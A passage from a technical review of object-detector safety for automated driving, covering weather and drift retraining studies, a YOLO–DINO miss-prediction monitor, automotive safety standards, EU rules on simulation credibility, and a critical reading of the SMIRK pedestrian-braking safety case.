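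The original version had no bad-weather training, and its coefficient averaged 83.9% over seven effects. The racing team then added synthetic images with all seven effects, along with more orange cones, and the average rose to 89.6%. Most of the gain came from sun flare (65% to 92.5%) and brightness (86.7% to 100%). Rain and darkness improved by only 2 to 5 points.

Two later versions, trained further, scored slightly below 89.6% but stayed above the original. For snow, the original scored 72.4% and the best retrained version only 69.7%. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that overtraining can make a detector less robust.

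The evidence for overtraining is weak. One of the later versions added more synthetic images and the other added real photographs of bad weather, so the type of training data changed along with the amount. The differences are also small. If the coefficient has a standard deviation of 25 points across images, as one detector's did in fog, an average over 100 images has a standard error of 2.5 points, almost as large as the drop for snow. Using the same 100 images for every version makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The snow software had already behaved oddly in the paper's other tests.

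The results give a team good reason to keep every version of its detector and compare the versions one effect at a time, because a detector can get worse in one condition even when its average rises by nearly 6 points.

### A large gain inside CARLA

*Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gain. Data drift is a change over time that makes a detector's input images differ from its training images. The researchers trained two YOLOv8 detectors to find stop signs and speed limits in CARLA, one on 1,613 images in normal conditions and the other on 4,296 images that also included tilted signs, low light and bad weather. They then tested both on the same drifted images.

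| Measure on the drifted test images | Normal training | Normal and drifted training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 58.27% | 97.50% |
| Recall | 55.62% | 96.87% |
| mAP at an IoU of 0.5 | 37.98% | 98.00% |
| mAP averaged over IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95 | 40.00% | 77.16% |

The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, with the same kinds of drift. A detector that has learned how CARLA draws tilted signs at night will do well on more of them. The study used no real images, so the scores don't measure how well the detector performs on real signs.

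The test set was also tiny, with only four images of each sign. That makes 32 images by the paper's count of eight signs, although the paper lists only seven. The second detector's recall matches finding 31 of 32 signs. With so few images, its true recall on this kind of image could be as low as 84%.

At least one of the first detector's two scores must also be wrong. Its average over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95 is higher than its mAP at 0.5, which is impossible because a box that passes a strict limit also passes a looser one.

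The second detector had 2.7 times as many training images as the first. A third detector trained on 4,296 normal images would have shown how much of the gain came from the drifted images.

In a follow-up a year later, *Enhanced Drift-Aware Computer Vision Architecture for Autonomous Driving*, the same group (Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues, 2025) concedes that training on the kinds of drift they had assumed cannot guarantee robust performance in the real world. They also found that a YOLOv8 detector with only normal training had a precision of 83.0% on 600 new drifted images. If the 2024 test had started from that figure, retraining could have added at most 17 points instead of 39, so the size of the gain depends heavily on which drifted images the team picks.

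In the follow-up, a second network classifies the sign inside each box YOLO returns. If the two classifications differ, the system enters a safe state and stays there until it receives a reset signal. This can catch a 30 sign that YOLO classifies as a 90. But if YOLO returns no box, the system takes the next image, so a missed stop sign doesn't trigger the safe state.

### Predicting a miss

A monitor for misses has to work without a box to check. Zimmermann and colleagues built one for people, using a second and more general network for comparison. They call the method Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction. It processes each image in four steps:

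1. YOLOv8l looks for people as usual, and the monitor copies its internal features from grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 positions.
2. DINO, a vision network that learned from unlabelled images, condenses the same image into 768 numbers.
3. A small network combines YOLO's features with DINO's numbers and reduces the result to a list of 64 numbers. Another network reduces DINO's numbers alone to a second list of 64.
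4. The monitor treats the two lists, a and b, as directions and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The monitor accepts the image if the similarity is above 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 33 degrees. Otherwise it raises a warning. Training changes only the small networks, not YOLO or DINO. They learn to produce a small angle for images in which YOLO finds every person and a large one for images in which it misses someone.

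The monitor warns by default, but it accepts many unfamiliar real images that it should reject. Random input would almost never reach the 0.843 similarity needed for acceptance, because two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a similarity near zero and a standard deviation of 0.125. Real images do not produce random directions, even when they are unfamiliar.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of the images in which YOLO found every person. The table shows YOLO's recall for people before and after the monitor removed the images it rejected.

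| Test images | Recall, all images | Recall, accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO validation set | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Photographs of rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unusual types, including weather | 29.1% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the monitor cuts the share of people missed by more than half, from 35.7% to 15.5%. In bad weather, where a car needs it most, the reduction is only about a sixth. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for unfamiliar types of image as well, but in its own results YOLO still misses about two thirds of the people in the unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts.

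Simpler methods that flag unfamiliar images hardly helped on the COCO photographs, raising recall to 65.5% at best. This makes sense because the photographs YOLO fails on are often ordinary ones with small or partly hidden people. A classifier that used only DINO's numbers reached 69.1%. Replacing the angle with an ordinary classifier that used both networks gave 83.7%, so the angle contributes little.

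Achieving the higher recall requires rejecting images that contain many people. YOLO finds 64.3% of the 10,777 people in the validation set, or about 6,930. At 84.5% recall, the accepted images can contain at most 6,930 / 0.845, or about 8,200 people, so at least 24% of all the people are in rejected images. The true share is probably much higher. If YOLO finds half the people in the rejected images, those images contain 59% of the total.

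Someone sorting a photo archive can set such images aside, but a car has to keep driving when its camera produces them. Even the 5% rate of unnecessary warnings would be a problem, because at 10 frames per second it averages one every two seconds. The car should therefore react only to warnings that persist across frames.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested on single photographs and reported no running times, although they expect running DINO alongside YOLO to add a significant delay. Another weakness is that they trained the monitor and set its threshold on photographs that had been used to train YOLO. YOLO probably makes fewer mistakes on those than on new images, so the monitor may have been trained on too few typical failures.

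A team could train such a monitor on the failures from its simulated tests, which come with exact labels. It would then have to test the monitor on real images, because the monitor might learn to recognise the renderer's faults instead of the detector's weaknesses.

The car also needs a planned response to a warning. The monitor gives one result for the whole image without locating a person the detector may have missed, so the car cannot steer around that person, but it can slow down. Suppose tests show that, when the monitor warns, the detector finds pedestrians reliably only within 27 metres. On the wet road from the earlier examples, a car with a one-second reaction time can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 34 km/h or less.

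### What the standards require

The long-established car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a detector can miss a pedestrian in fog without malfunctioning. Four newer documents address this problem.

| Document | Status | What a team has to provide for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, known as SOTIF | International standard since 2022 | The triggering conditions, tests of the known ones, and an estimate of the risk from unknown ones |
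| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 as a specification, a step below a full standard | Safety requirements, suitable data, tests and monitoring for AI in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | American standard, first published in 2020 | A safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, with independent assessment and measurements in service |
| AMLAS | Guidance from the University of York, 2021 | A safety argument for the learned component, with 34 pieces of evidence |

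ISO 21448 is the standard that most closely matches the searches described earlier. Under it, a team writes down what the system should do, identifies the hazards and their consequences, and looks for conditions that could trigger those hazards. If the risk is too high, the team changes the system or narrows its operational design domain. It then tests the known dangerous scenarios and explores for unknown ones. If a search in simulation finds that an orange vehicle makes the detector miss traffic cones, that unknown scenario becomes a known one.

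The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so altered stop signs belong in a separate security analysis. It does not set a recall at which a detector becomes compliant, and the team must decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

### When simulation counts as evidence

EU Regulation 2022/1426 on approving fully automated vehicles accepts simulation as part of the evidence, but the manufacturer has to show that the simulation is credible. (The EU's AI Act largely leaves vehicles to approval rules like this one.) The credibility assessment covers five properties, shown here with examples for a camera detector.

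| Property | Example for a camera detector |
|---|---|
| Capability | The team states which effects the simulator can draw, and what it leaves out |
| Accuracy | The detector makes similar errors on real images and their simulated copies |
| Correctness | Tests show that the simulator's software and labels are free of serious errors |
| Usability | The people running the tests have the training and procedures they need |
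| Fitness for purpose | The simulator suits the conditions in the vehicle's ODD |

UN guidelines on validating automated driving use the same five properties and combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service. The UN forum that developed the guidelines later adopted the global regulations for driverless vehicles, in June 2026.

For the wet-road example, 3,000 successful simulated runs would therefore not be enough. The manufacturer would also need paired real images from wet roads as evidence that the simulated images are accurate.

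### SMIRK, a complete safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. The code and data are also public.

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and estimates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a YOLOv5s detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether the object resembles the training data, and simple rules check whether the result is physically plausible. If both checks pass, SMIRK brakes with full force.

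The ODD is deliberately narrow, covering only single-lane country roads in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at speeds up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands upright and either stays still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which is within the 80-metre range in most of the requirements.

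The safety case follows the six stages of AMLAS:

1. **Scope.** The team identified two hazards for the learned component. It could miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it could brake for something else, which the driver can hardly counteract.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turned the hazards into measurable limits, and reviewers from several organisations inspected them.
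3. **Data.** Scripts generated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes.
4. **Training.** Developers trained the detector from scratch, without COCO weights, and tested it on 139,526 images.
5. **Verification.** Engineers from another company, who had no part in the training, tested it on 208,884 images that had not influenced its development.
6. **Deployment.** The team ran the whole system in simulated driving scenarios.

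The simulator had only eight human figures. The team used three for training, two for the developers' own tests and three, including the only child, for verification. This is a stricter test than splitting the images at random, because the figures in the test images do not appear in the training images. The team also kept frames from the same video together when dividing the development data.

### What the anomaly detector costs

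By itself, the YOLOv5s detector raised too many false alarms. In the developers' tests, it produced 444 within 80 metres, which is 0.42% of the images, while the requirements allow 0.1%. Cones caused twice as many of these false alarms as spheres did.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then restores it. The team trained it on the development images, so it restores familiar figures well and unfamiliar shapes badly. SMIRK rejects an object if the average squared error between the original and restored images is above 0.004. The autoencoder could detect large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog when it processed the whole camera image, but an unfamiliar shape made too little difference to the error. The team therefore gave it only the area around the detected box, which means it cannot flag a pedestrian whom YOLO missed.

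It cut false alarms from 444 to 13 in the developers' tests and from 330 to 23 in the verification tests. SMIRK rejected every cone, cube, sphere and pyramid. The remaining alarms came from real pedestrians whose boxes had an IoU below 0.5, and braking for them would have been right.

The anomaly detector also increased misses within 80 metres in the verification tests, from 210 to 2,972. Over all distances, it added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them (92%) were of a construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data. His miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. The people in the training data were a man and a woman in casual or business casual clothes and a man in business clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected the worker because he looked different from them.

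On a real road, far more people would look unfamiliar to the anomaly detector. Once it has rejected an object, SMIRK also treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the scene, so one mistaken rejection of a worker in the road would prevent SMIRK from braking for him at all. The rule makes sense for cones, but a team that considers missing a pedestrian worse than braking for a cone would at least let later frames overturn the first decision.

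### Two misses in five frames

The table shows four of SMIRK's requirements and the results of the independent verification.

| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5s alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
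| Groups of five consecutive frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The complete system fails the last requirement, which as written sets a limit of 1%. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement because they apply a limit of 3% in their results. Without the anomaly detector, the system would meet the last requirement but fail the one on false alarms.

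The requirements also conflict with each other. Suppose the detector uses its full allowance and misses the pedestrian in 7% of frames, and the misses are independent. The chance of no miss in five frames is 0.93⁵, or 69.6%. The chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴, or 26.2%. That leaves

100% − 69.6% − 26.2% ≈ 4.2%

of five-frame groups with two or more misses, four times what the written requirement allows and still above 3%. The 7% limit applies only within 50 metres, but about 59% of the verification images within 80 metres fall in that range. Even if the detector missed nobody farther away, about 2.5% of all the groups would fail. To keep the share at 1%, independent misses could occur in only about 3.3% of frames.

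The misses were far from independent. YOLOv5s alone missed the pedestrian in 0.14% of frames. If those misses were independent, about 0.002% of the groups would contain two or more, but the observed share was about 70 times as high. With the anomaly detector, the miss rate was 2.0%. At that rate, about 0.4% of the groups would contain two or more independent misses, but the observed share was 2.3%.

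If the autoencoder rejects the worker in one frame, it will probably reject him in the next, because the two frames look almost the same. A run of n consecutive misses causes n + 2 overlapping groups of five frames to fail, so the average run length can be estimated from the total misses and failed groups. The complete system had 2,972 misses and 3,499 failed groups. If no misses were isolated, there were about 264 runs, averaging 11 frames, or just over a second. A car at 70 km/h covers about 22 metres in that time.

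A 7% limit on the average miss rate would allow such runs, so the requirements should also limit the length of a gap, as in the earlier example, which set a limit of 0.2 seconds.

### Twenty-five scenarios

To test the whole system, Borg and colleagues combined three starting positions, three distances, six pedestrian figures, three walking speeds, five crossing angles and three car speeds:

3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations

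They used pairwise selection to reduce these to 25 scenarios, which they say cover every pair of values. But the six figures and five crossing angles alone form 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all. For example, none has the child moving straight towards the car. They also added 13 scenarios with simple shapes, selected in the same way from 324 combinations, and then repeated the tests with random changes of up to 10% in every number.

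SMIRK began braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios as soon as the radar's estimate of the time to collision fell below four seconds, and it never braked for a shape. The pedestrian detector took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image, well within the 100 available at 10 frames per second.

Two of the 25 scenarios ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian was 15 metres away, and SMIRK slowed the car from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the car hit her. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting her. Both scenarios count as passes because the test required SMIRK to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

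The second collision is hard to explain. With full braking on a dry road from the first moment, the car should have slowed to about 5 metres per second before reaching someone running at 3 metres per second. Either the braking started later than the recorded times suggest, or the brakes had almost no effect. This discrepancy does not show up under the pass rule, but it would have under a limit on impact speed.

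Even complete pairwise coverage would leave gaps, because 25 scenarios can cover at most 25 of the 54 combinations of pedestrian figure, distance and car speed. None of the 25 scenarios has a child close to a fast car, so these tests would miss a SMIRK failure that occurs only in that combination. The random changes do not fill these gaps, because they stay close to the selected scenarios.

### Outside Pro-SiVIC

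The safety case supports claims about SMIRK only inside its simulator. The team did not compare the simulated images with real ones, so the tests would not satisfy the accuracy part of the EU's credibility assessment.

Several simplifications make the simulated task easier than a real one. The scenes contain only what the scripts placed there, and the background hardly changes apart from the moving clouds. A real country road has signposts, tree trunks and rubbish bins, any of which might set off a false alarm. The car also stood still while the team collected the training and test images, so the images have no blur from the car's motion. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature, and the shapes share a simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests.

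Even another simulator could give different results. In earlier work, some of the same researchers ran very similar emergency-braking tests in two simulators and found considerable differences. They suggest running SMIRK in other simulators and comparing its behaviour there with physical tests.

Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real vehicle, and the work on data and deployment to change most. The developers state that nobody should ever use SMIRK itself in a real vehicle. The published safety case gives companies an example of how to connect each hazard to a requirement, a dataset and a test. Outsiders can also use it to find errors, such as the two different limits for the five-frame requirement.
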